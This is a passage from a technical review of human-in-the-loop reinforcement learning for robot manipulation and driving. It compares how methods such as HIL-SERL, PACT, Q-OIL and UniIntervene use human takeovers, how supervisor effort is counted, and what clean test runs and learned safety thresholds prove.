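HG-DAgger's average over these ten tasks is 54%. The paper reports 49.7%, but that figure includes two more tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where takeovers were impractical and the baseline was ordinary cloning. HIL-SERL succeeded every time on those two tasks as well. It learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations without any takeovers, so that result isn't evidence of whether takeovers help.

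The runs are faster because of the discount factor, which was 0.97 for the memory card task, with ten steps per second. Seen from the start of a run, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23, and success after 8.3 seconds only 0.08. Reinforcement learning therefore favors faster runs, while training a policy to copy people does not push it to be faster than they are.

The difference in success rates is harder to interpret because the comparison didn't include IWR or Sirius, which give recoveries extra weight and might have narrowed the gap.

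Luo and colleagues tested what takeovers contributed by replacing them with more demonstrations, 200 instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. Takeovers seem to matter most when the robot has to keep reacting to contact. The dashboard policy, for instance, learned to lift both arms when the part jammed and approach again. When an experimenter forced a gripper open halfway through, the policy grasped the part again and carried on.

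### Credit for mistakes in rescued episodes

Treating all the data alike can give the critic misleading values when takeovers are long and successful. Suppose a robot grips a plug badly at step 40 and fumbles until step 60, when the operator takes over and gets the plug into the socket at step 100. The episode is recorded as a success. With a discount factor of 0.98, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.36 at step 50, during the fumbling. If the critic learns that value, it rates the bad grip as a reasonable way to plug something in, even though the robot might never have succeeded alone.

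HIL-SERL's critic computes its target for the last step before a takeover using the action that the policy would choose next, not the one the human chose. If the critic's values were exact, the policy's mistakes before the takeover would therefore get credit for the final reward only if the policy could recover from them by itself, in which case they would only waste some time.

But the critic is a neural network trained on little data. That data shows the human's actions succeeding from this position and contains little about what follows from the policy's own actions, so the critic can easily assign both a high value. That value then propagates back to the earlier fumbling. The error should shrink as the robot tries its own actions and fails, but this requires more practice on a real robot, which these methods are meant to reduce.

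### Lowering the value of the poor segment

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the critic directly. Its method, PACT, first finds the poor segment. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, on the assumption that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. After each rescued episode, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The poor segment starts there, at $t_a$, and ends at $t_r$, when progress starts rising steadily again or, if it doesn't, just before the takeover.

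The size of the correction comes from the moment of the takeover. If $s_h$ is the state at that moment, $a_h$ the human's first action and $a_\pi$ the action the policy would have taken, PACT calculates

$$A_{\text{cf}}=\max\bigl(Q(s_h,a_\pi)-Q(s_h,a_h),\,0\bigr).$$

This is positive only when the critic prefers the policy's action to the human's. PACT takes that as a sign that the critic is overrating what the robot was doing, and lowers the targets in the poor segment to

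$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))-e^{-3(t_r-t)/(t_r-t_a)}A_{\text{cf}}.$$

If the critic values the policy's action at 0.5 and the human's at 0.4, the target falls by 0.1 at the end of the segment, by about 0.02 in the middle and by 0.005 at the start. The reduction is larger for later steps because they are more likely to have caused the takeover. A separate loss moves the policy towards the human's first action and away from its own rejected one.

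On five real tasks, average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. The average takeover rate during training fell from 47% to 32%. The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. On a block-insertion task, the full PACT method reached 90% after 30 minutes. It reached 60% without the critic's correction and 80% without the extra policy loss, so correcting the critic seems to matter more.

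The correction makes the critic pessimistic but not necessarily accurate. On the segments that PACT flagged, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. Some underestimation is intended, since the return in those episodes includes the reward from the human's rescue. Liu and colleagues say the method is better suited to systematic overestimation than to precise values.

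A more basic concern is that PACT assumes the human's first action is better than the policy's, which Teegavarapu and colleagues found is often untrue. When the human's action is worse, a correct critic produces a positive $A_{\text{cf}}$, and PACT lowers the values without good reason. The progress model can also mistake a sensible retreat for a failure, because demonstrations of smooth progress rarely include retreats.

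### Q-OIL: a bonus that stays where it is

Teegavarapu and colleagues leave the values of the robot's earlier actions alone and make the human's actions more attractive. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives every takeover step a small bonus $b$ and trains two critics:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)&\rightarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\bigr],\\
Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)&\rightarrow r+b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{takeover}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\bigr].
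\end{aligned}$$

The first critic is an ordinary one for the task reward. The second, the optimistic critic $Q_{\text{opt}}$, adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of future return from the first. The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}}$, with a weak imitation term that pulls it towards the human's actions.

The bonus was 0.025 in most of the experiments, compared with a reward of 1 for success. Leaving the imitation term aside, the policy favors the human's action in a given state unless the task critic's value for another action is more than 0.025 higher. The bonus therefore steers the policy toward the human's actions early in training, when the critic can't yet distinguish between actions, but still allows it to switch later to an action that the critic values clearly more.

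Using two critics keeps the takeover bonuses from raising the value of the mistake just before a takeover. With only one critic, the future term would include future bonuses. In a 20-step takeover with a discount factor of 0.99, once the policy has learned to act like the supervisor there, the bonuses would total about 0.46 at the start of the takeover and add 0.45 to the value of the mistake. That is more than the 0.37 that a successful finish is worth 100 steps in advance. The robot would learn that getting into trouble increases its reward, like the driving policies that learned to provoke takeovers.

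Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. With two critics, success was stable across the range, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. In a simple 20-by-20 grid, where a noisy program acted as supervisor, the single critic's values became inflated across all the visited squares and the learner got stuck. The two-critic version's values rose towards the goal, and it learned an efficient route.

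The second critic keeps Q-OIL from adding to the credit that ordinary task rewards can give to a rescued mistake, but it doesn't remove that credit, which is what PACT targets. Q-OIL's developers also argue that the bonus fades out because takeovers become rarer and training batches contain fewer of them. In a short run, this happens only partly. In their later two-arm experiments, humans controlled 11 to 18% of all training steps with Q-OIL.

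Q-OIL did best in the comparison of six algorithms under human supervisors. HIL-SERL's learning method and RLIF both failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. On a real arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. However, only one person supervised the real robot, and each test had only 10 to 20 episodes. In simulation, Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the supervisor was poor. With a perfect supervisor, most of the methods did well, and even HG-DAgger was competitive.

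### Rewarding the rescue and penalising its cause

RLIF penalises the learner's last action before a takeover, while Q-OIL rewards the human actions that follow. The penalty and the reward don't conflict, because they apply to different actions. For example, a bad grip can deserve a penalty and the movement that corrects it a bonus.

It also makes sense for the critic to pass the penalty back to earlier actions, which may have made the takeover unavoidable, but not the bonus, which they did not help bring about. A combined method could therefore include a penalty like RLIF's in the reward for both of Q-OIL's critics and keep the bonus in the optimistic one. The penalty would have to be smaller than RLIF's, because in a task where the reward for success is 1, two or three penalties of 1 could give a successful episode a lower return than doing nothing.

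Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, combine the two ideas in a slightly different form. They keep a cloned policy fixed and train a second one that adds a correction to its movements. If the cloned policy would move the gripper 3 mm to the right and the human moves it 1 mm to the left, the second policy learns to add 4 mm to the left. The steps before the takeover receive a penalty that shrinks with distance:

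$$\tilde r_{t-i}=r_{t-i}-\lambda\rho^{\,i},\qquad i=0,\dots,I-1.$$

Here $t$ is the last step before the takeover, $\lambda$ is the largest penalty and $\rho$ sets how quickly it shrinks. Only the first few takeovers in an episode lead to penalties, so that the penalties can't outweigh the reward for success. On all five real tasks, Res-HIL beat HIL-SERL after ten minutes of training. Copying the corrections was critical to its success, and the penalty mainly sped up training.

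### Deciding how much a human action should count

A fixed amount of imitation can be too little in one state and too much in another. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, learn a weight $\beta(s)$ for each state. The policy's training then includes the loss

$$\beta(s)\bigl(\lVert a-a_h\rVert-\lVert a-a_n\rVert\bigr),$$

which moves its action $a$ towards the human's action $a_h$ and away from the rejected one, $a_n$. In states with takeovers, the target for $\beta$ depends on how much better the critic rates the human's action than the policy's current one. In states the robot handles alone, training pushes $\beta$ towards zero.

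The critic has limited influence on this weight. The method uses a logistic function to convert the difference in value into a target weight. If values stay between 0 and 1, as they should when success earns 1, the target can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. In tests on pressing a bell, fixing the weight at 0.5 everywhere gave 76% success. Replacing only the critic-based target with 0.5 still gave 100%, although the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Most of the benefit in success rate seems to come from reducing the human's influence where nobody took over.

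In another test, the operators stopped steering the robot back towards the goal and only moved it away from danger. Success at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a fall from 66% to 30% for a rival method that copies the corrections more directly. Being less dependent on good corrections is useful when a supervisor can see a problem but can't demonstrate a good solution.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human actions to define a region in which the policy may search freely. It first learns a reference policy and estimates of that policy's value from successful human experience. These estimates set a lower bound on the online critic's value for the reference action. When a takeover occurs, training also ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding actions below the reference action. Another network scores how close an action is to what people did in similar states,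 and the region contains every action that scores at least 90% as high as the reference action. The policy maximises value within this region with no penalty for differing from the human, and every action outside it has a lower value than the reference action.

ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials on five real tasks. With an imitation penalty added inside the region, success at routing a two-branched cable was 45% after about 70 minutes of training, compared with 90% without the penalty. That comparison used one training run per version. Removing the boundary raised success at fitting a gear from 95% to 100%, so the boundary can also reduce success.

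### Why HIL-SERL does worse in later studies

HIL-SERL's perfect scores in its own study contrast sharply with its results as a baseline. The table gives the range across each study's tasks.

| Study | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's own, tasks with takeovers | 100% | 2–95% | – |
| PACT | 10–85% | – | 62.5–95% |
| OHP-RL | 16–98% | 12–64% | 68–100% |
| ReF-HIL | 0–16.7% | 5–86.7% | 91.7–100% |

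Training time is probably a large part of the explanation. Luo and colleagues trained the original HIL-SERL policies until they stopped improving, which usually took one to two and a half hours, though the timing belt task took six. They list between 18,000 and 50,000 steps for most tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 on their real arm, and let the baselines run longer on one task because HIL-SERL had learned nothing within the smaller budget. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, so a comparison over a similar period ends well before HIL-SERL might have finished training.

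Short training time would also explain why the ranking of the two older methods reverses. HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks in the ReF-HIL study, although both started with the same 20 demonstrations. HG-DAgger copies the human, which gives a usable policy almost at once, while HIL-SERL's critic has to learn the value of every earlier step from a reward that comes only at the end of the task. With more time, HIL-SERL can keep improving beyond the human's performance.

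But training time can't be the only explanation, because HIL-SERL trained for 143 minutes on PACT's hardest task and still succeeded only 10% of the time. Episodes in that study could last 400 steps, compared with 100 to 200 in the original assembly tasks. A discount factor of 0.98 reduces a reward 100 steps away to 0.13 of its value and one 400 steps away to about 0.0003, so long episodes may have left the critic with very little to learn from. PACT did better under the same limit, which counts in its favour.

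The operators may also matter. HIL-SERL's developers knew to avoid habitual long rescues, whereas the ReF-HIL protocol lets the human continue until the task is complete. ReF-HIL's separate reference can use the resulting successes, but such long takeovers could destabilise HIL-SERL. The original HIL-SERL team also chose cameras for each task, fixed errors in the success classifier and, by its own account, didn't vary the starting conditions extensively. Later teams had to get HIL-SERL working on their own robots while developing methods they hoped would outperform it.

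HIL-SERL's own results are therefore good evidence of what an experienced team can achieve with enough training time. The later results show that the system is hard to get working quickly elsewhere. They are a less reliable measure of how much better the new methods are than HIL-SERL, and none of these studies compares the new methods with one another on the same tasks.

### Tuning large pretrained policies

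Retraining a large vision-language-action model after every few corrections takes a lot of computation. Teegavarapu and colleagues adapted such a model to two tasks for a two-armed robot with 25 demonstrations, froze it, and used Q-OIL to train a small policy that corrects its movements. The model plans 32 steps at a time, while the small policy receives new camera images every eight steps and can react sooner.

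The experiments compared Q-OIL with the same set-up without the bonus, so the methods differed only in the bonus and its second critic. In the first task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and push the bottle in. Q-OIL completed the whole task in 50% of 30 test episodes, and the version without the bonus in none. In the second task, the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. Q-OIL completed this in 70% of ten episodes, and the version without the bonus in 30%. Both methods greatly improved on the original model in the first half of each task, so the bonus helped most with the difficult final movements.

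Q-OIL also required fewer takeovers. On the backpack task, the supervisor took over 17 times, compared with 36 without the bonus. The gap in success on that task is far too large to be luck in the test episodes, although each method had only one training run. On the coffee task, the difference between seven and three successes out of ten could easily be chance.

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 (2025) is a vision-language-action model that learns from a mixture of its own attempts and human corrections. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, outlines its training method. A critic estimates the advantage of each short sequence of actions, which is how much better the sequence turned out than the critic predicted from the starting state. The model then goes through imitation training again with the advantage as an extra input, so it learns what good and bad actions look like and can produce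 good ones on request. The method treats human corrections as good actions regardless of the critic's estimates.

Relying on human takeovers is risky on a humanoid because the operator has to match the robot's whole body and both hands before doing anything useful. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back at first. *ROVE* therefore divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, when the operator is getting into position, and a recovery stage, when the task moves forward again. It assigns a penalty of 1 to each ordinary step and a penalty of 500 to both a failed attempt and the end of the adaptation stage.

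This second penalty keeps the robot's mistakes from getting credit for the rescue that follows. If the operator finishes the task 100 steps after adapting, the state just after the penalty has a value of about −100, and the state just before it about −600. The states during the robot's mistakes and the operator's first hesitant movements therefore have low values, but those during the recovery don't.

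The critic then has to learn from a mixture of good and bad attempts. ROVE favours the good ones by giving more weight to targets above the critic's current estimate than to those below. Suppose half of the attempts from some state lead to a return of −100 and half to −600. An ordinary critic learns the average, −350. If higher targets count nine times as much as lower ones, the estimate becomes −150, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Because the critic estimates the value of states, not actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. ROVE labels the 30% of action sequences with the highest advantage as positive and the rest as negative, and the model learns from both.

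Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of data, ended with a lower success rate than its starting policy on both tasks and often hesitated, much as the operators had. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than its developers' own version of the π\*0.6 recipe. That version treated all human actions after the adaptation stage as good, but its critic also had a different training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of judging the corrections.

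Placing the penalty at the start of the takeover, so that the hesitant movements counted as part of the recovery, gave 50% success on the whiteboard task. The fairest comparison is a version that used the same lookahead to estimate values but placed the penalty after adaptation, which reached 65%. With 20 trials per policy, the difference is three successes.

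## How many takeovers the methods need

A supervisor's effort can be measured in four ways. Suppose someone watches a robot for an hour and takes over 60 times, for five seconds each time, while the software records ten steps per second. The supervisor has then made 60 takeovers, controlled the robot for 3,000 steps, controlled it for five minutes, and watched it for an hour. Researchers could truthfully report any of these figures as the human effort, but reporting five minutes makes the method seem much less demanding than reporting an hour.

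HG-DAgger copies recoveries, so it learns from all 3,000 steps. RLIF penalises one action per takeover, so it gets 60 penalties, and longer takeovers wouldn't add any. Either method takes up the supervisor's whole hour, because they can't do much else while they watch.

### The published counts

None of the six studies in the table reports the number of separate takeovers in its main results. A dash marks any other quantity missing from those results.

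| Method and task | Study | Demonstrations first | Steps under human control | Time under human control | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, parked cars | Kelly and colleagues | 10,000 steps | up to 10,000 | – | – |
| EIL, small car, right turn | Spencer and colleagues | one run | 311 of 1,120 | about 1 minute | – |
| HACO, MetaDrive | Li and colleagues | none | 8,316 of 30,000 | – | about 50 minutes |
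| RLIF, peg insertion | Luo and colleagues | five runs | – | – | 20 minutes |
| HIL-SERL, most tasks | Luo and colleagues | 20–30 runs | – | – | 1–2.5 hours |
| PVP4Real, mobile robots | Peng and colleagues | none | – (2,000 steps in all) | – | 7 minutes supervised, under 15 in all |

The times for RLIF and HIL-SERL include resets, computation and deliberate stops, so the robots were moving for less time than the table suggests.

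Some unreported figures can be estimated from the published ones. HACO ran at about ten steps per second, so its 8,316 steps come to roughly 14 minutes of human driving. EIL's 1,120 steps make 16 runs if each run had the full 70 steps. Its algorithm is designed for at most one takeover per run, so that would mean at most 16 takeovers. RLIF's peg task took six rounds, and if each round had five runs, as in the simulations, the arm moved for at most two and a half of the 20 minutes. Kelly and colleagues could have counted HG-DAgger's takeovers from its uncertainty log, but they didn't publish a number.

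Reported counts of separate takeovers vary widely. Q-OIL needed 17 to adapt a pretrained two-armed robot to the backpack task, while the pavement robot LaND learned from 1,926 disengagements. The two-armed robot could already do part of its task, whereas LaND started without a driving policy, so neither count is a useful guide for a problem like the other.

Mixing the measures can also distort a comparison within one study. Li and colleagues compare the 50,000 steps of human budget that HG-DAgger and IWR used with HACO's 8,316 steps of human control, but the 50,000 includes steps on which the learner drove and the person only watched. HACO used 30,000 steps by the same count, so the other two methods needed less than twice as much of the person's time, rather than six times as much.

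Li and colleagues also recorded an hour of expert driving, about 36,000 steps, and a policy cloned from it reached the destination in 1% of test runs. A policy trained with HACO under 50 minutes of human supervision reached it in 83%. Both took a similar amount of a person's time, so in this case takeovers were a much better use of it than demonstrations.

Training in a simulator can take longer than the robot results suggest. Peng and colleagues trained PVP on MetaDrive for about 40,000 steps, which would take a little over an hour at HACO's speed. Supervisors also need breaks between sessions. Participants in the HACO study rested for at least three hours after each nearly hour-long experiment.

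### What theory says about sample sizes

The error bounds for cloning and DAgger have corresponding bounds on the amount of data needed. Spencer and colleagues summarise these: the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the length of a run, while the number of labels needed for DAgger grows only with $T$.

Later work narrowed this gap. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability, and assumed that the policy could in principle match the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator also always chooses the same action in the same state, the number of demonstrations has to grow only linearly with $T$. It doesn't have to grow at all if the total reward of a run stays within a fixed range, as in a task that either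 succeeds or fails. The quadratic growth can return when the policy has to learn a separate rule for each time step. Without further assumptions, methods that ask the demonstrator for labels during training can't improve on these results in the worst case.

Takeovers can still be useful despite this result. People brake differently on different days and react to things the robot's camera can't see, so a policy often can't match them exactly. Small errors can also compound exponentially in continuous control, as the work on action chunking described. But the result does undermine the argument that takeovers must beat demonstrations on long tasks simply because linear growth is slower than quadratic.

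For RLIF, Luo and colleagues derive a bound on the number of recorded transitions that are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy for the takeover reward:

$$N=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of possible states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\epsilon$ is the shortfall in total takeover reward that the designer will accept, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $C^*$ measures how well the supervisor's behaviour covers the best policy's. For each action in each state, divide how often the best policy takes it by how often the supervisor does; $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 if the two behave identically and becomes very large if the supervisor hardly ever visits a state that the best policy visits often.

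The bound has the same form as the one for learning from the true task reward, so in this analysis replacing that reward with takeovers doesn't make learning harder. But the bound is far too loose to predict how much data a method needs. Luo and colleagues' six-by-six grid has 36 states. With $C^*=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, on a scale where the maximum total reward is 100, the bound gives 36 million transitions. In their experiment, the policy found the right route within 20 rounds of five runs. For a robot with a camera, the number of possible images is so large that the bound gives no useful number.

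The proof also assumes that the supervisor supplies a fixed share $\beta$ of the data, and its hidden constants include a factor of $1/\beta$. This factor has little effect if $\beta$ is 0.95, but it is 100 if the supervisor controls only 1% of steps, unless the learner's own data has the same coverage. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysis is for a different algorithm from the one RLIF runs.

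These results all measure data in demonstrations, labels or transitions rather than takeovers. Converting those into takeovers requires knowing how often the supervisor will step in and for how long. The results also depend on quantities that nobody knows before training, such as the error of the best available policy, how much a single mistake worsens performance, or the value of $C^*$. Theory can suggest that a longer task will need more data, but a designer who wants a number for a particular robot has to run a pilot.

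### Rarer takeovers, longer watching

As a policy improves, people take over less often, so training produces less takeover data. In HIL-SERL's learning curves, the takeover rate fell to zero on the tasks shown, and takeovers also became shorter. HG-DAgger's takeover rate on the same tasks didn't fall consistently, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that its policies weren't steadily improving.

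The smaller the share of steps a person controls, the longer they must supervise to collect a fixed number of human steps. Each round of HG-DAgger was meant to collect 2,000, which requires supervising 4,000 steps if the person controls half of them and 100,000 if they control 2%.

As a simple model, suppose a robot arm attempts a task every 20 seconds, including the reset, and at first needs a takeover in half of its attempts. Suppose also that it learns enough from every 20 takeovers to halve that rate. The figure of 20 takeovers is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it.

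| Takeovers so far | Attempts that need a takeover | Watching so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 1 in 16 | 1.6 hours |
| 120 | 1 in 128 | 14 hours |
| 180 | 1 in 1,024 | 114 hours |

The number of takeovers grows steadily, but the time spent watching roughly doubles with each halving. The last 20 takeovers require 57 hours of watching. Reporting only the 180 takeovers, at a few seconds each, would suggest that the work took a few minutes.

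The model may underestimate the value of late takeovers. Each one reveals a problem that the earlier data didn't fix, so the robot could learn more from it than from an early one. The model may also overestimate their value, because the remaining failures could have many unrelated causes, and fixing one would then do little for the others. Either way, the supervisor spends most of the later hours watching the robot succeed.

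### How much a clean run proves

Watching a robot succeed does provide evidence that it is reliable. If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The values of $p$ that a clean run rules out at 95% confidence are those for which this chance is below 5%. Solving for the boundary gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

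because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes therefore takes about 3,000 clean ones. At 20 seconds each, that is nearly 17 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes.

HIL-SERL's perfect test scores are strong by the standards of the field, but a policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. There were no failures in 1,200 trials across all 12 tasks, so the average failure rate is probably below 0.25%. The robot also assembled a complete shelf ten times out of ten, with up to two attempts allowed for each part, but its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26%. The takeover rate at the end of training is weaker evidence than the tests, because a rate of zero over the last 20 episodes is compatible with needing help in one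 episode out of seven.

The calculation assumes conditions that training usually violates. The policy must stay fixed, because updating it produces a new policy with its own failure rate. The test episodes must be independent of one another and resemble those the robot will face later, so 3,000 laps of one road on one sunny afternoon are a poor test. The tester must also choose the number of episodes in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 3,000 episodes in a row without one, even from a policy that fails too often.

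Supervisors can miss failures. If they notice only 90% of them, 3,000 clean episodes bound only the rate of noticed failures, and the same bound on all failures requires about 3,300. Supervisors can also take over when no harm would have occurred, which makes the policy look worse than it is.

### Handing takeovers to software

Some of the watching could go to a program. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added a second network to HIL-SERL that monitors the robot and makes most of the corrections itself. It predicts what the next camera image will look like, in a compressed form, and estimates from this prediction how close the robot is to finishing. If $V_t$ is that estimate at step $t$, between 0 and 1, the risk score is

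$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\varepsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\bigr],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the progress expected per step, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, $K$ is 5 and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9. A robot stuck at 0.4 then has a score of about 0.05, and one stuck at 0.9 a score of about 0.008. The software intervenes when the score is high enough. This is close to what Teegavarapu and colleagues found in people, who took over after progress had stalled.

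To correct the robot, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a promising state that the robot reached later in that episode. A separate policy, trained by cloning, then steers the robot towards that state.

On five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone to 14.6%. Deng and colleagues report this as "57% fewer human interventions", but the figure measures steps, and the number of separate takeovers may have changed by a different amount. Average success rose from 81% to 88%. They describe this as an 8.6% gain, which is relative to the original 81%. With 20 trials per task, the gain is seven extra successes in 100 trials, which could easily be chance, although all five tasks improved. The reduction in human control is more convincing. That reduction doesn't account for the human work that went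 into the memory of past interventions, so the saving is largest when a team can reuse the memory for a long time.

A monitor trained in advance can't adjust as the robot improves, so *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns during training which of three controllers should act: the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or a program assembled from preset movements that uses the estimated positions of objects. Using either of the last two carries a small penalty, which encourages the return of control to the policy once it can manage.

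| Method, average over five tasks | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL guides the robot and recovers from failures using a single demonstration. UniIntervene only ties with HIL-SERL on success here, which is another reason not to rely on its earlier lead. UniIntervene++ cut human control to almost nothing. On towel folding, the share of human control was 77% with HIL-SERL and zero with UniIntervene++. Part of that human work has shifted to supplying the preset movements and a working system for locating objects.

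The two studies also show that the share of steps a human controls in one experiment is a poor guide to the share in another. Both studies used the same model of robot arm, came from overlapping teams and included wiping a whiteboard, but HIL-SERL's supervisor controlled 30.5% of the steps on that task in the first study and 63.1% in the second.

### One supervisor, several robots

Less human control should let one person look after more robots. If three robots each need a person 34.3% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need help at once about 27% of the time. If each needs a person 14.6% of the time, this falls to about 6%. With ten robots that each need a person 0.77% of the time, it would be about 0.3%.

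These figures hold only if somebody knows when a robot needs help. One person can't watch ten robots closely, so the software has to alert them, as it did when each participant in Hoque and colleagues' study supervised three simulated robots. UniIntervene++ still relies on a person as a safety backstop, who has to be watching when something goes wrong. That person may therefore have to watch for more than the 0.77% of steps under human control. A car in traffic often can't stop and wait for help the way a slow robot arm might be able to.

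As in any robot-gated system, the takeovers also reveal less about what a person would accept. When UniIntervene is the gate, an uninterrupted stretch shows only that estimated progress kept rising. A robot that wipes a whiteboard quickly but presses hard enough to scratch it may score well on progress. A person would probably stop it, but the risk score has no term for damage.

The policy can also learn errors from the automated corrections. UniIntervene++ stores its own corrections in the same buffer as human ones, and HIL-SERL's training draws heavily on that buffer. If the software regularly corrects a grasp clumsily, those movements get the same extra influence in training as a skilled operator's.

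With an automated helper, a falling human takeover rate also no longer shows that the policy is improving, because the helper may be causing the fall. Lin and colleagues address this by periodically making the policy act without the helper. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it, and the unassisted periods grow longer after repeated passes. This is a sensible check on whether the helper is hiding a weak policy. However, it would fail a robot that had found a better route, and it can't detect a fault that leaves the path unchanged, such as squeezing an object too hard.

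People could check for such faults without watching every episode. If a person reviews 300 randomly chosen episodes that only the software supervised, and would not have taken over in any of them, the share of episodes with a missed takeover is probably below 1%. At 20 seconds per episode, that is about 100 minutes of video. The review adds human judgement back to the data, but it comes too late to protect the robot, and a recording may not show how hard the gripper was squeezing.

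## Whether the policy learns the limits of safe states

A low takeover count doesn't show whether a policy has learned where safe states end. To find out, experimenters can test four claims separately:

1. The policy stays inside the permitted set in familiar conditions.
2. It recovers when it starts near the edge of the set or past it.
3. It produces a signal that warns when it is near the edge.
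4. The edge it has learned matches real danger, including states where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable.

A car that has learned only to follow a single line down the middle of the road stays within the safe states, but it may neither recover nor give a warning if it drifts off that line. A car can also recover from every position its supervisor objected to and still misjudge where the safe states end, for example if the supervisor never noticed black ice.

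*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) describes the control barrier function, a tool from control engineering, as keeping a system in the safe set and forcing it to recover if it gets out. Studies of takeovers mostly report success rates from ordinary starts, which provide evidence about whether a policy stays in the safe set but little evidence about whether it can recover after leaving.

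### The doubt threshold

The most direct test of a warning signal comes from Kelly and colleagues. HG-DAgger's learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. The software measures how much the proposals vary and calls the result doubt:

$$d_N(o_t)=\lVert\operatorname{diag}(C_t)\rVert_2.$$

Here $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and its diagonal holds the variance of each output. If the variances are 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is 0.05.

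The software logs the doubt at every takeover. The threshold $\tau$ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the later takeovers happened under policies most like the finished one. The estimated permitted set then contains every state with doubt at or below the threshold:

$$\hat{\mathcal{P}}=\{x_t : d_N(o_t)\leq\tau\}.$$

Because $\tau$ is a mean, the estimated set usually includes some of the states where the supervisor took over. For example, if the logged doubts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.4, and three of the four takeover states count as permitted. Including them may be right, since the finished policy has trained on recoveries from such states and may now cope there. $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ therefore describes the states this policy is likely to manage, which are not quite the same as those the supervisor would allow.

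In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy from random states inside and outside the estimated set. They kept the starting heading within 15 degrees of straight and the starting speed at 4–5 m/s, so that starts outside the set wouldn't be extremely dangerous.

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
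| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were 12 times rarer inside the set than outside it, and road departures were 20 times rarer. So the threshold separates easier starting states from harder ones, even when they look broadly similar.

The collision figure is easier to interpret than the departure figure. Starting positions spanned 12 metres from side to side, but the road's two lanes together are only 6 metres wide, so some cars may have started off the road. If those starts counted as departures, part of the twentyfold difference is due simply to where the experimenters placed the car. The two rates inside the set are identical, which suggests that they come from only a few events.

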